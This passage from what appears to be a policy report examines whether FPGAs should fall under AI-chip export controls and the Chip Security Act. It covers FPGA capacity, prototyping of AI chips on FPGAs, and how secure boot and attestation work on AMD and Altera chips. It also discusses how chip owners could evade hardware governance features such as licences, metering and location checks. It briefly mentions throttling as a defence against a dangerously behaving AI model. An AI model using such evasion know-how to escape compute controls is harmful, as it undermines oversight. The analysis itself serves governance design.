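| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 47,000–187,000 | $0.45–1.8 billion | 9–36 MW |

The FPGA prices leave out servers and networking, which would add a lot to the cost of a system with thousands of cards. The estimates also assume that the work divides perfectly across the cards, which is far from what researchers have demonstrated. *MCF* (2026) links four small AMD KR260 boards, which together produce 17.3 tokens per second from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and use part of their power for communication.

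If one Atlas does the work of 3.2 DGX H100s, as Positron's figures indicate, 39 Atlas servers costing $6.8 million would replace all 1,000 GPUs. Matching the GPUs' memory bandwidth would take about 380 Atlas servers and $67 million. Different weight precisions and a baseline that underused the GPUs could account for most of this tenfold difference, so a regulator should not rely on the lower estimate without an independent test.

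The H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. The B200 has about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so it would take about ten V80s to match one B200, even for decode alone.

### Do FPGAs below the thresholds matter?

FPGAs are too weak and too expensive to be a serious substitute for GPUs in frontier AI. Matching 1,000 H100s in training would cost between 4 and 18 percent of the FPGA market's annual sales, and the largest AI companies use far bigger clusters. Inference with the biggest models would also be awkward. Yang and colleagues mention Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At just over 4 bits each, its weights alone would fill the memory of about 47 V80s or 19 H100s. The largest model they tested on FPGAs had 20 billion parameters.

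Someone who wanted memory bandwidth without an AI-chip licence would also have better options than the V80. Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card launched at $999 with a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes per second. The V80 has less bandwidth and costs over nine times as much. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 and falls outside 3A090 because Nvidia does not sell it for data centres. A mandate that covered FPGAs like the V80 but not such cards would do little to limit access to inference.

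The objection that an arithmetic threshold overlooks inference is still a good one. Rating the V80 at 4 percent of an H100 is about right for training but far too low for generating answers for one user. The error matters where a quick answer from a modest model is valuable, as in drones and radar. ASU News also describes low latency and adaptability as the main attractions of FPGAs in those uses. The error could also matter in data centres if a company with few GPUs used FPGAs for decode.

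The larger gap is fixed chips designed for memory bandwidth, with only as much arithmetic as decode requires. Such a chip could have a low TPP and still be cheaper and faster than any FPGA at generating text. A bandwidth limit like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act could cover it, while today's FPGAs would mostly stay below the memory part of that limit. Positron's move from Atlas to Asimov suggests that companies may test such designs on FPGAs before manufacturing them.

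## Prototyping and emulating AI chips on FPGAs

An FPGA can matter to AI as a tool for designing AI chips, even if it does almost no useful AI work itself. Designers load an unfinished chip design into large FPGAs and test it before paying a foundry to manufacture the chip. Nvidia uses FPGAs this way. Its vice president Narendra Konda, quoted by the US design-tool company Synopsys, credits an FPGA system with making Nvidia's software teams more productive.

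### Running a chip that does not exist yet

Chip designers write in the same hardware description languages as FPGA engineers. A foundry needs months to turn a design into silicon, and an error found afterwards can mean paying for a new set of masks and waiting again. Simulation software can test the design beforehand on an ordinary server, but only very slowly, because a few dozen processors have to compute the behavior of billions of logic gates. An FPGA runs the design much faster because it is configured as the circuit itself, with all the gates operating at once.

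No single FPGA can hold a modern AI chip. Engineers often reckon on about twelve gates per lookup table, which gives even AMD's largest, the VP1902, room for only about 100 million gates. A design of 10 billion gates therefore needs about a hundred of these FPGAs, and preparing it takes several steps:

1. Engineers replace the parts that an FPGA cannot copy directly, such as the chip's memories and clock generators, with FPGA equivalents.
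2. Software divides the design into one piece per FPGA and looks for cuts that few signals cross.
3. Where more signals cross a cut than there are wires, the software makes several signals take turns on each wire.
4. The FPGA maker's tools produce a separate configuration file for each piece, which can take many hours.
5. The system loads all the files, connects the FPGAs to memory and a host computer, and starts them together.

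Sharing wires is a major reason the copy runs slowly. According to AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC*, the VP1902 has 2,328 ordinary inputs and outputs that run at up to 3.2 gigabits per second. At that rate, one wire can carry at most 64 signals for a design running at 50 megahertz, and carrying 128 would halve the design's speed. Larger FPGAs help because the design has to be cut in fewer places. AMD says the VP1902 has twice the capacity of the older VU19P and claims that systems built with it run twice as fast.

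Engineers can also choose better places to divide a design. In *Synopsys HAPS-200 and ZeBu-200 Expand the Industry’s Highest Performance Hardware-Assisted Verification Portfolio*, Schirrmeister (2025) recommends natural boundaries, such as the links between dies in a package. Teams can then test each part alone before joining them, which Synopsys says works for designs above 60 billion gates. GPUs suit this approach because they contain many copies of the same processor, so a team can leave most of them out of many tests.

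Konda reports a speed of 50 megahertz for Nvidia's designs. The other speeds below are typical values, and the simulation and emulation figures vary widely with the design.

| How the design runs | Speed | Time for a trillion clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation software on a server | 1 kHz | 32 years |
| Emulation | 5 MHz | 2.3 days |
| FPGA prototype | 50 MHz | 5.6 hours |
| Finished GPU | 1.8 GHz | 9 minutes |

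The prototype does in a day what the finished GPU does in about 40 minutes. That is enough to start an operating system, test the drivers and run small pieces of a neural network, so programmers can have much of the software ready when the first chips arrive. The prototype also exposes errors that appear only after billions of cycles. Schirrmeister writes that an advanced chip can need quadrillions of test cycles. A single prototype would take 231 days to run one quadrillion, which is why large companies buy many systems. Konda says Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, so it has little time to write the software after the chips are made.

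### Prototyping and emulation

Engineers use both prototyping and emulation to run a chip design on special hardware before manufacture. They use emulation mainly to find errors in the circuit, so they want to see what every register holds and to load a corrected version quickly. Prototyping is mainly for running software and connecting the design to real equipment, so execution speed matters more.

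The same FPGAs can be used for both prototyping and emulation. Synopsys's HAPS-200 prototyping system and ZeBu-200 emulator use the same VP1902 hardware, and Schirrmeister explains that a customer can convert one into the other by changing the software and cables. In emulation, the whole design advances on synchronised clocks, which makes it easier to examine. In prototyping, parts of the design can run on separate clocks, and some connections to outside equipment exceed 400 megahertz even though the main design runs at tens of megahertz. HAPS-200 holds up to 10.8 billion gates and ZeBu-200 up to 15.4 billion. In March, Synopsys (2026) added versions of both with 12 FPGAs per unit, aimed largely at AI chips.

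AMD (2023) announced the VP1902 in June 2023 as an "emulation-class" device and named the three leading design-tool companies, Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, as collaborators. Siemens uses it in its Veloce proFPGA CS prototyping system. CNX Software's *AMD Versal Premium VP1902 SoC FPGA provides 18.5M logic cells* lists Intel's rival device, the Stratix 10 GX 10M, at 10 million logic cells. AMD and Intel count cells slightly differently, but the VP1902 is clearly much larger.

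Some emulators do not use FPGAs to emulate chips. Cadence's Palladium machines use processors that Cadence designed for emulation, while its Protium prototyping systems use FPGAs. A control on large FPGAs would therefore not cover Palladium, one of the main products that chip designers use for the same purpose.

### Does this count as AI use?

A prototype of an H100 would run the same neural networks as the real chip, but about 36 times more slowly, which gives it a TPP of about 440. One VP1902 has 6,864 hard multipliers with a combined TPP of about 430. The prototype would need more than a hundred of these FPGAs to do about as much AI arithmetic as the multipliers in one of them can do, so nobody would buy it to run models.

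It makes more sense to treat running AI on FPGAs separately from using them to design AI chips. Running AI depends on how much arithmetic the FPGA can do, while chip design depends on how large a circuit it can hold. A rule that measures only arithmetic will therefore miss an FPGA's usefulness for chip design.

TPP does miss it, since only the extreme one-bit count described earlier would make the VP1902 an AI chip.

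A data-centre test might cover the VP1902, because AMD's product brief lists "data center" among its target applications, alongside emulation, aerospace and test equipment. Read literally, that is marketing for data centres, so an exemption for other markets might not apply. But the Chip Security Act also requires a product to fall under one of the AI-chip codes or be "functionally equivalent". A rack of FPGAs loaded with the H100's design is functionally equivalent in the strict sense, but it runs at a thirty-sixth of the speed, so Commerce would have little reason to treat it as an AI chip.

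The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, could cover the VP1902 by accident. The chip's transceivers can carry about 1,500 gigabytes per second counting both directions, which exceeds the bill's interconnect limit of 1,100. A prototyping system containing the chip could therefore need a licence for sale to a Chinese company. Adding the minimum TPP that would spare ordinary networking FPGAs would also remove this control. If Congress wants to restrict chip-design equipment, it should do so explicitly, since a bandwidth limit would miss emulators built from other processors.

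An end-use rule fits the problem better. It could require a licence whenever the seller knows that a customer will use the equipment to design a chip above the 3A090 thresholds. Sellers would often know, because large systems need a lot of technical support. The rule would be harder to apply when a customer buys the system for a phone chip and later uses it to emulate an AI chip. Engineers can also rent emulation capacity over the internet, and the November 2026 rule on remote access would not apply to VP1902s without an AI-chip code.

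### Chinese customers and the Cadence case

Some Chinese companies build prototyping systems, and others use them. AMD names S2C, a Shanghai supplier of these systems, as a partner for its large FPGAs. The partnership shows that AMD's chips can reach Chinese design teams, but it doesn't show which of those teams design AI chips.

Chinese FPGAs would be a poor substitute for the largest American ones. The Atlantic Council finds that China's state-backed makers are starting at the low end of the market. A design that now takes a hundred VP1902s would take about a thousand FPGAs a tenth the size, so it would have to be split in many more places and run at a slower clock speed. The foundry presumption also makes it hard for Chinese makers to order a large FPGA on an advanced process. A Chinese team could still use older American FPGAs, other emulators or simulation software, so losing access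 to the VP1902 would probably delay its chips more than prevent them.

Cadence's sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) are the best-documented sales of chip-design hardware to a restricted Chinese customer. NUDT answers to China's Central Military Commission, and the U.S. government put it on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organisations, in 2015 for building supercomputers with American parts. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to exporting hardware, software and designs to NUDT. *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) reports that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university under an alias and that the subsidiary's staff installed equipment on the university's campus.

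The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists ten hardware sales worth $22.0 million and 22 loans of hardware and related software worth $9.9 million. It describes the goods only as hardware for electronic design automation, so they may have been Palladium machines rather than FPGA systems. An internal email about moving the equipment refers to emulators, and a Cadence vice president complained in 2016 of losing "multi-billion gates business" by withholding new hardware from this customer. The case is therefore good evidence of Chinese demand for emulation, but it only weakly supports the claim that this demand relied on FPGAs.

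The order also shows that the export rules control this equipment lightly. The main hardware code, 3B991.b.2.c, carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a licence for China. Cadence broke the law because of who the customer was. If FPGA prototyping systems have the same code, they are controlled less strictly than the chips inside them. A bare VP1902 far exceeds the pin and transceiver limits in 3A001.a.7, and that entry generally requires a licence for China.

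The US government briefly went further with software. In May 2025 the Commerce Department sent letters to the three big design-tool companies that treated China as a whole as a diversion risk and required a licence to sell design software to any Chinese company (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The letters covered software and technology but did not name the hardware code. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on July 2 (Synopsys, 2025), and Siemens's digital industries software chief reported the next day that the company had resumed its sales (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Even a software-only rule could hamper FPGA prototyping, because dividing a new design among the FPGAs takes specialised software.

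#### What a location or licensing feature would add

Cadence's customer gave an address that does not exist but closely resembles one on the NUDT campus. A chip that reported its location could have revealed this to the compliance staff in California, who noticed the warning signs only in 2020. But one technician told colleagues that "they don't have internet access at this facility", so a location check that timed a reply over a network would have failed. The Commerce Department could treat a missing reply as a warning sign, though many legitimate design centres also keep their machines offline.

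Cadence's local staff already knew where the equipment was, since engineers had supervised its installation and returned to repair it. A requirement to report the location of every service visit would have provided the same information without any new circuit. This requirement would work less well for a single FPGA board, which a customer can install without help.

Licensing looks more useful. After Huawei and two other companies were added to the Entity List, gaps in Cadence's systems let them keep downloading its software, but the Bureau of Industry and Security found that they did not receive the keys to unlock most of it. Makers of prototyping systems could similarly issue short-term licences for the software that prepares each new design, and customers could install these without connecting the machine to the internet. However, a design already on the FPGAs would keep running after the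 licence expired, and the maker would not know from the licence whether the next design was an AI chip.

### FPGAs as test beds for governance hardware

Engineers can use the same methods to test security features for AI chips. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a secure processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. It would inspect or encrypt the data passing through and could block the chip if its licence expired. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. When they wrote, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues do not specify whether those components include an FPGA.

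FPGAs are well suited to prototyping the processor part of the proposal. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest reusing open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose developers already test them on FPGA boards. Engineers could add the circuits for checking licences and signing replies, attack them, and fix any errors before an AI-chip maker commits them to silicon. This could save a lot of time under the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline.

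A slow FPGA prototype can show that a location check works, but will make it look much less precise than it would be in the finished chip. Suppose a chip takes 100,000 clock cycles to sign a reply to a location challenge. On a prototype running at 50 megahertz, that takes 2 milliseconds, during which a signal could make a round trip through optical fibre to a point 200 kilometres away. On a finished chip running at 1 gigahertz, it takes 0.1 milliseconds, equivalent to 10 kilometres. The prototype also cannot test the enclosure or the tiny fuses that Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing on the AI chip if someone tampers with it.

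In some cases the FPGA could be the final product. Inspectors monitoring an agreement between governments might need only a few thousand devices, too few to justify the cost of a custom chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which two rival blocs each supply a security processor and the system locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc could build its processor from its own FPGAs. Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to image a sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the approved design. On an FPGA, those images would show the fabric and hard blocks but not the security circuit, so inspectors would have to verify the configuration file as well.

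## What features fixed in silicon can control on a programmable chip

If an FPGA is a covered chip, a mandate could require its maker to add a security feature. A simple argument says that no such feature can work:

1. A governance feature works by controlling what the chip's logic does.
2. On an FPGA, the user defines that logic after the sale.
3. Nothing fixed in the chip constrains how the user defines it.

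Each premise is partly wrong, so it doesn't follow that a maker cannot build in a feature that governs an FPGA, whatever its speed. But the third is close enough to the truth to rule out some features that would work on a GPU.

Users define the logic in the fabric, but they can't redefine the hard blocks. On AMD's Versal AI Core VC1902, the hard blocks provide about nine tenths of the processing performance even if exact 8-bit multipliers fill the whole fabric. SambaNova's SN40L has no fabric, so SambaNova could put a counter or an off switch beside every compute unit. The argument that users define the logic therefore applies mainly to chips that do much of their work in the fabric.

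### From power-on to a working circuit

Each time the chip starts, the configuration controller loads the owner's design into the fabric. How much the fixed part of the chip constrains the user depends on what the controller checks during loading and on whose behalf.

The controllers rely on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. The chips keep some hashes and keys in fuses, tiny links that a company can blow once and never restore.

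#### AMD Versal

AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026) describes how a Versal chip starts:

1. Fixed circuits put the test ports in a secure state and clear the controller's registers.
2. The same circuits hash the boot code, which is permanent, and compare the result with a stored copy. By default, a mismatch only produces an error message, and the loader decides later what to do about it. Blowing a fuse makes the chip stop immediately instead.
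3. The boot code clears the controller's memory. It can also monitor temperature and voltage and test the cryptographic circuits, but only if someone has blown the fuses that turn these checks on.
4. The boot code reads the loader, a program that comes with the configuration file. Fuses determine whether it checks the loader's signature or decrypts it.
5. The loader then loads everything else, including the fabric, and carries out any further checks.

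The important checks on the files a chip loads are optional. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025) lists a "non-secure boot" with no signature check, decryption or checksum. A chip booted this way accepts any file in the right format.

An owner who wants more security can choose between two boot modes or combine them. In one, the owner creates a key pair, signs the configuration file with the private key and stores a hash of the public key in the fuses. The chip then rejects files without a valid signature. In the other, the fuses hold a secret key, and the chip rejects any file whose loader is not encrypted with it, according to AMD's *Symmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (S-HWRoT) Boot Mode (Encryption Required)* (2021). A chip in either mode can never return to non-secure boot.

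The owner holds the keys in both cases, and they also cover the loader. AMD's instructions tell customers to sign the loader with their own key. AMD also publishes the loader's source code, so a customer can build a different version. If AMD put a governance feature in the loader, an unwilling owner could remove it and sign the modified loader. The only parts the owner can't change are the boot code and the circuits around it, and AMD can't change those either in a chip it has already made.

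#### Altera Agilex

The controller on Altera's Agilex chips is the Secure Device Manager, a small computer with its own processors, cryptographic circuits and key storage. Like the controller on a Versal, it starts from permanent boot code and then runs firmware supplied in the configuration file. A major difference is that Altera signs this firmware. Altera's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) explains that the company also develops the firmware and that the design software adds it to each configuration file automatically.

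According to the Agilex 7 design guidelines from Intel (2023), which then owned Altera, the chip always checks the firmware's signature and checks the configuration file for unexpected changes. Checking who made the rest of the file is optional. The owner turns that check on by blowing the hash of its own root key into the fuses, and Altera says that nobody can turn it off again.

Decryption is optional too, and the owner chooses the key and where to keep it. A key in fuses is permanent, while a key in battery-backed memory can be erased or replaced. A third method stores the key outside the chip, encrypted with a value unique to that chip, which comes from tiny manufacturing differences. In each case, the controller decrypts the file and sends the settings to the fabric.

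The owner can add a second signature to Altera's firmware, according to Intel's Agilex 7 security guide (2023). This lets the owner choose which of Altera's releases its chips will run, but not write a replacement.

| Step | AMD Versal | Altera Agilex |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent boot code | Always runs | Always runs |
| Signature on the controller's firmware | Optional, with the owner's key | Always required, with Altera's key |
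| Signature on the rest of the configuration file | Optional, with the owner's key | Optional, with the owner's key |
| Decryption | Optional, with the owner's key | Optional, with the owner's key |
| Loading | By firmware the owner can replace | By Altera's firmware |
| Report on what the chip loaded | A status register records the security settings | Optional signed report |

#### Whom the checks protect

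Fixed hardware does constrain the user's design on both chips, because every design must go through the controller to reach the fabric. But with the default settings, the controller accepts almost any design, and the stricter settings enforce the owner's choices. *Security*, Frost's technology brief on Agilex 5, presents these features as a defence against people who would steal, copy or alter a customer's design. Under a governance mandate, the owner may be the person trying to get round these features.

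*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that companies don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. Researchers have broken the configuration protections on some older FPGA families. Outsiders can't easily judge the protections on newer families, because AMD and Altera release their detailed security manuals only under non-disclosure agreements.

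#### What a signed report reveals

On Agilex chips, the controller can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and what it has loaded. According to Altera, the controller measures the configuration and signs the result, and an outside computer compares the result with known measurements from the design software. Frost says this checks whether the chip is the expected FPGA, with the expected configuration and security settings.

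A measurement can identify only configurations that the verifier already expects. A cloud company knows which configurations it installed, so a match shows that nobody has changed them. A regulator who receives an unfamiliar measurement learns only that the configuration isn't on the list. The hash doesn't reveal whether the design is for a radar or a neural-network accelerator, and changing one lookup table in either produces a completely different hash.

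Even a matching measurement can reveal little about AI use. Microsoft's Brainwave and the FlightLLM design build a processor in the FPGA's fabric and feed it instructions. When the owner switches to another neural network, the configuration and its measurement stay the same. The regulator would know that the FPGA contained a processor for neural networks, but not which network it was running or for how long.

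The status register on a Versal records only whether the chip started with signature checks or encryption and which protections were on. To turn this record into an attestation, something on the chip would have to sign it with a key that the owner's loader could not copy or misuse.

### Six proposed functions

Another problem with the argument is that several proposed governance features do not need to control what the chip's logic does. A chip can prove its identity, or refuse to start, without anyone understanding the circuit in its fabric.

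| Function | What a hard block can do alone | Role of the fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Prove which chip it is | None |
| Location check by timed response | Sign the reply | May carry messages, but nobody has to trust it |
| Licence to load a configuration | Refuse to load or erase the design | None |
| Usage metering | Count time, and count operations in other hard blocks | Its operations stay invisible unless the design reports them |
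| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Turn off or slow transceivers | Has to cooperate if the limit depends on what is at the other end |
| Throttling | Slow memory, AI engines or other hard blocks | Cannot be slowed selectively for AI |

#### Device identity

A hard block can prove a chip's identity by itself. An inspector sends it a random number, the block signs the number with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's records. Using a new number each time prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. A serial number printed on the package or stored in a readable register would be much weaker proof, because anyone can copy it.

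Altera already has most of this. An Altera product summary lists attestation for Agilex 7, Agilex 5 and some Agilex 3 chips. But Altera does not allow any other security feature until the owner has turned on authentication, so a chip fresh from the factory would not attest. The Agilex 7 guidelines also call for a particular type of connection to the flash memory and 128 kilobytes of space there for certificates, so attestation also depends on how the circuit board is designed. A mandate on Altera alone would need either firmware that could prove the chip's identity without the owner's key or a rule that buyers must set up authentication themselves.

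#### Location by timed response

Of these functions, Congress is most interested in location checks. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A timed location check is the same identity check, but it also measures how long the chip takes to respond.

The hard block can sign the reply, but the messages need a route to it. On Agilex chips, they can come from the chip's own processors or from a small circuit in the fabric that passes requests to the controller, so the user's design may carry them. This isn't a serious weakness, because tampering with the route can't make the signed reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. The design can delay or drop a message, but that only makes the chip look further away or missing.

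For example, the nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 20 through ordinary optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. If the controller needs at least 10 milliseconds to sign, the server can subtract that time, so a reply that takes 20 milliseconds would still be good evidence that the chip is not there.

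The result depends on the private key staying inside the chip, which is harder to ensure on Versal than on Agilex because the owner's loader runs the Versal controller after the first stage of start-up. AMD would need either a private key that the loader could use but not read, or boot code that signed the reply before the loader took over. If existing chips have neither, a firmware update can't add them securely, because the owner controls the firmware.

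#### A licence to load a configuration

Preventing a design from loading is the strongest control a fixed block can provide. A controller could check for a valid licence at every start and leave the fabric blank without one. The check would not require analysing the design or rely on any circuit in the fabric. The licence could cover any configuration the owner wanted to load. Limiting it to approved configurations would raise the separate problem of who signs or screens them.

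*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes the most detailed design for such a licence, written for GPUs. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles. At start-up, the chip's firmware looks for a licence and checks that it has the regulator's signature and is unused. The firmware then records the licence as used and starts counting down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

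Petrie's design needs no new hardware if the chip already checks its firmware, refuses older versions and has some memory the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these conditions. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months. A determined owner could still attack the hardware physically, but would find this hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

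Like the H100, Agilex chips run only firmware signed by the maker, and Altera could in principle add a licence check to that firmware. The chip's controller can already stop a running design by locking the device and erasing its configuration when it detects signs of tampering, and an expired licence could trigger the same response.

Several details would still be harder than on a GPU:

- **Old firmware.** Each configuration file carries a copy of the controller's firmware, so an old file brings back the old firmware. Altera can cancel old firmware keys by blowing fuses, but files that rely on those keys would then stop loading. Customers would have to rebuild them, including designs they had finished testing years ago.
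- **Counting cycles.** A GPU has a main clock that tracks its activity fairly well. The user of an FPGA chooses the clocks in the fabric and may run several at once. A licence should therefore count the controller's own clock. Petrie's example of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about six days on a GPU at 1.8 gigahertz, but would last 58 days on a controller running at 200 megahertz.
- **Remembering used licences.** Agilex 7 chips have four permanent counters, each running from 0 to 63, which owners use to cancel old files. If Altera set aside one such counter for licences, it could record 63 of them. Monthly licences would last just over five years, much less than the working life of many FPGAs.

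Restarts make the counter problem worse. In Petrie's simplest version, turning the chip off discards any unused allowance, so 63 restarts would use up the counter. Petrie's alternative avoids this by having the chip generate a random request at each start, which the regulator signs and returns. That works for a data centre with a network connection, but would be inconvenient for equipment that restarts often or stays offline.

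A firmware licence would not work on a Versal, because the owner could replace the loader that contained the licence check. The chip's permanent boot code would accept any replacement the owner had signed. To prevent this, AMD would have to make a new chip whose boot code either checks the licence itself or accepts only loaders signed by AMD. Customers who now write their own loaders would lose some control over their products.

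#### Usage metering

A licence based on time measures how long the controller has been on, but not how much AI work the chip has done. An FPGA that filtered radio signals for a month would use the same allowance as one that ran a language model for a month. Multiplying the time by the chip's peak speed gives an upper limit on its AI arithmetic, but this may be far above the real amount.

Arithmetic is easier to count in some parts of an FPGA than in others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal to put small security blocks inside AI chips, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and its own usage allowance. Adding a block to each of the VC1902's 400 AI Engines would take fewer than 16 million transistors, a tiny addition to a chip with billions. The hard multipliers could have counters too.

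A counter fixed in silicon cannot detect multipliers that the user builds from lookup tables. On the VC1902 it would miss little, since the hard blocks do most of the arithmetic. On the VU19P, which is mostly fabric, a meter on the hard multipliers would miss more than three quarters of the arithmetic the full chip could do. A counter built into the user's design could count the rest, but the user could leave it out.

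Identifying AI work from its side effects is also harder on an FPGA. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Nobody has properly tested how well this works when the user tries to hide the training. Another suggested sign is the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, but an FPGA's fabric has no instructions to count unless the user builds a processor in it.

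Metering is immature even for GPUs. The H100 has internal counters for arithmetic, memory access and traffic between chips, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must resist a hostile owner, because firmware can access them. Ansari also judges that on-chip metering in general needs research and development.

#### Limits on chip-to-chip links

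Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so limiting the links between them could stop an owner from assembling a large cluster. An FPGA's transceivers, which drive these links, are hard blocks, so the controller could switch some of them off or cap their speed regardless of the design loaded into the fabric.

A cap on an FPGA's transceivers would be very blunt, because the chip uses the same transceivers to exchange data with a radar antenna, a telephone network or another FPGA. Customers who bought the chip to move data would lose the most, while an owner running AI on a single card might not notice.

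A better limit would use the encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues suggest, and allow fast connections only to approved partners. Some Agilex 7 chips have fast encryption circuits that can protect up to 800 gigabits per second when combined with logic in the fabric. That is about as much as fourteen 58-gigabit transceivers carry in one direction. But the user's design determines what goes through the encryption circuit, and could send data straight to a transceiver instead.

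The maker could close that route by placing a fixed encryption block between the fabric and every transceiver, which would require new silicon. Hundreds of ordinary pins could still carry data at lower speeds, and a hard block can't detect whether the device on the other end is a sensor, a memory chip or another accelerator.

#### Throttling

Throttling slows a chip instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose it mainly as a defence against an AI model that behaves dangerously while running. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and looked for controls that would slow language models with little effect on the rest of the chip.

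The best controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's processors share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80 percent when processing the prompt. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80 percent when writing the answer. The controls would be cheap because GPU makers already use similar circuits for other purposes.

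An FPGA's fabric has no equivalent of this shared cache. Instead, it has hundreds or thousands of small memory blocks, and the user connects each one to whichever circuits need it. A design may give every multiplier its own memory or join the blocks into a few large stores. Because the user decides where the data paths go, the maker has no central path to narrow.

External memory is easier to throttle, since FPGAs usually reach it through hard memory controllers. In Ma and Forzani's simulation, cutting a GPU's memory clock to an eighth slowed text generation by 68 percent. The effect on an Alveo V80 could be larger, since with an eighth of its memory bandwidth, its upper bound for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would fall from 205 to about 26 tokens per second. A maker could also cap the clock of the AI Engines on a Versal chip. Altera says the controller on Agilex chips already handles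 power management, so it is a natural place for such a control.

These measures would slow every other job that used the same hardware. Ma and Forzani therefore set clock controls aside as useful but coarse. On an FPGA, most of the controls that remain available are coarse.

### Whether a chip runs, and what it computes

On an FPGA, the functions that work best are identifying the chip, locating it and controlling whether it may run, while functions that depend on what the chip is computing work badly. The same is true of a GPU, but the difference is smaller because the GPU's maker knows what every circuit does and supplies firmware that the chip needs to run.

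CNAS's study describes a security module that would block a chip without valid firmware or an up-to-date licence. An FPGA maker could build that module into the configuration controller. In the CNAS design, the approved firmware and software would then help enforce limits on how people use the chip. On an FPGA, however, much of that enforcement would depend on the customer's own circuit, which the maker did not write and the module can't interpret.

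Fixed features can therefore be used to govern FPGAs, but an FPGA maker is right to resist a mandate that requires it to measure or limit AI work in the fabric. A regulator with the power to stop a chip could still use it to enforce other rules. For example, it could withhold the next licence from an owner who refused an inspection, even if it could not learn from the chip what the owner had been doing.

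### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act asks for much less than most of these proposals. Its purpose is to discover whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, so it does not need a meter or a limit on links. Huizenga's June text also contains rules of construction, which tell courts and officials how to read it. Under these rules, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require:

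- a mechanism that may hinder a product's capability or function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area
- a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware

A licence that stops an FPGA from loading its configuration is effectively a kill switch, and throttling hinders function. The bill would therefore not direct Commerce to require the most powerful feature that a hard block can provide. The rules of construction don't expressly forbid Commerce from choosing such a feature, but a chipmaker would have a strong argument that Congress didn't intend it.

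Features fixed in silicon can still support identity and location checks on a programmable chip. The bill allows "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" if it uses secure software or firmware. Chipmakers have said different things in public and in private about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives said in technical discussions that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

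Nvidia's reported answer cannot be assumed to hold for FPGAs in general. Nvidia controls the firmware on its GPUs, and Altera does the same for Agilex, but AMD leaves the Versal loader to the chip's owner. The VC2802, the FPGA most likely to be covered by the Act, is a Versal chip. If it has no signing key that the loader cannot access, a secure location check would need new hardware, which the bill does not direct Commerce to require.

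#### Inspections and company statements

The bill's other options do not depend on the chip's design. One is a periodic inspection or inventory at the place where the buyer said the products would be. Another is a periodic statement by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all its covered products are accounted for. The bill calls this statement an attestation, although a company makes it, not a chip. A US company that makes such a statement must show that it keeps secure, continuous control of the products, including their repair and disposal.

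These options suit FPGA cards in data centres reasonably well. A US cloud company that owns and runs its own Versal cards could account for them the same way it accounts for its GPUs. A foreign server company that buys the cards and resells them could not do the same, so Commerce would probably have to rely on inspections. The bill lets Commerce use different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

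Rehman objects that the inspections only have to be periodic. An owner who knows the date could move equipment before the inspector arrives, or bring back cards that had been elsewhere. Random visits would be better, as would adding a hardware identity check. An inspector could connect a laptop to each FPGA, send it a random number and check the signed answer. This test would work even if labels had been swapped or the building had no internet connection. On Agilex chips, the test could use the attestation features that Altera already sells.

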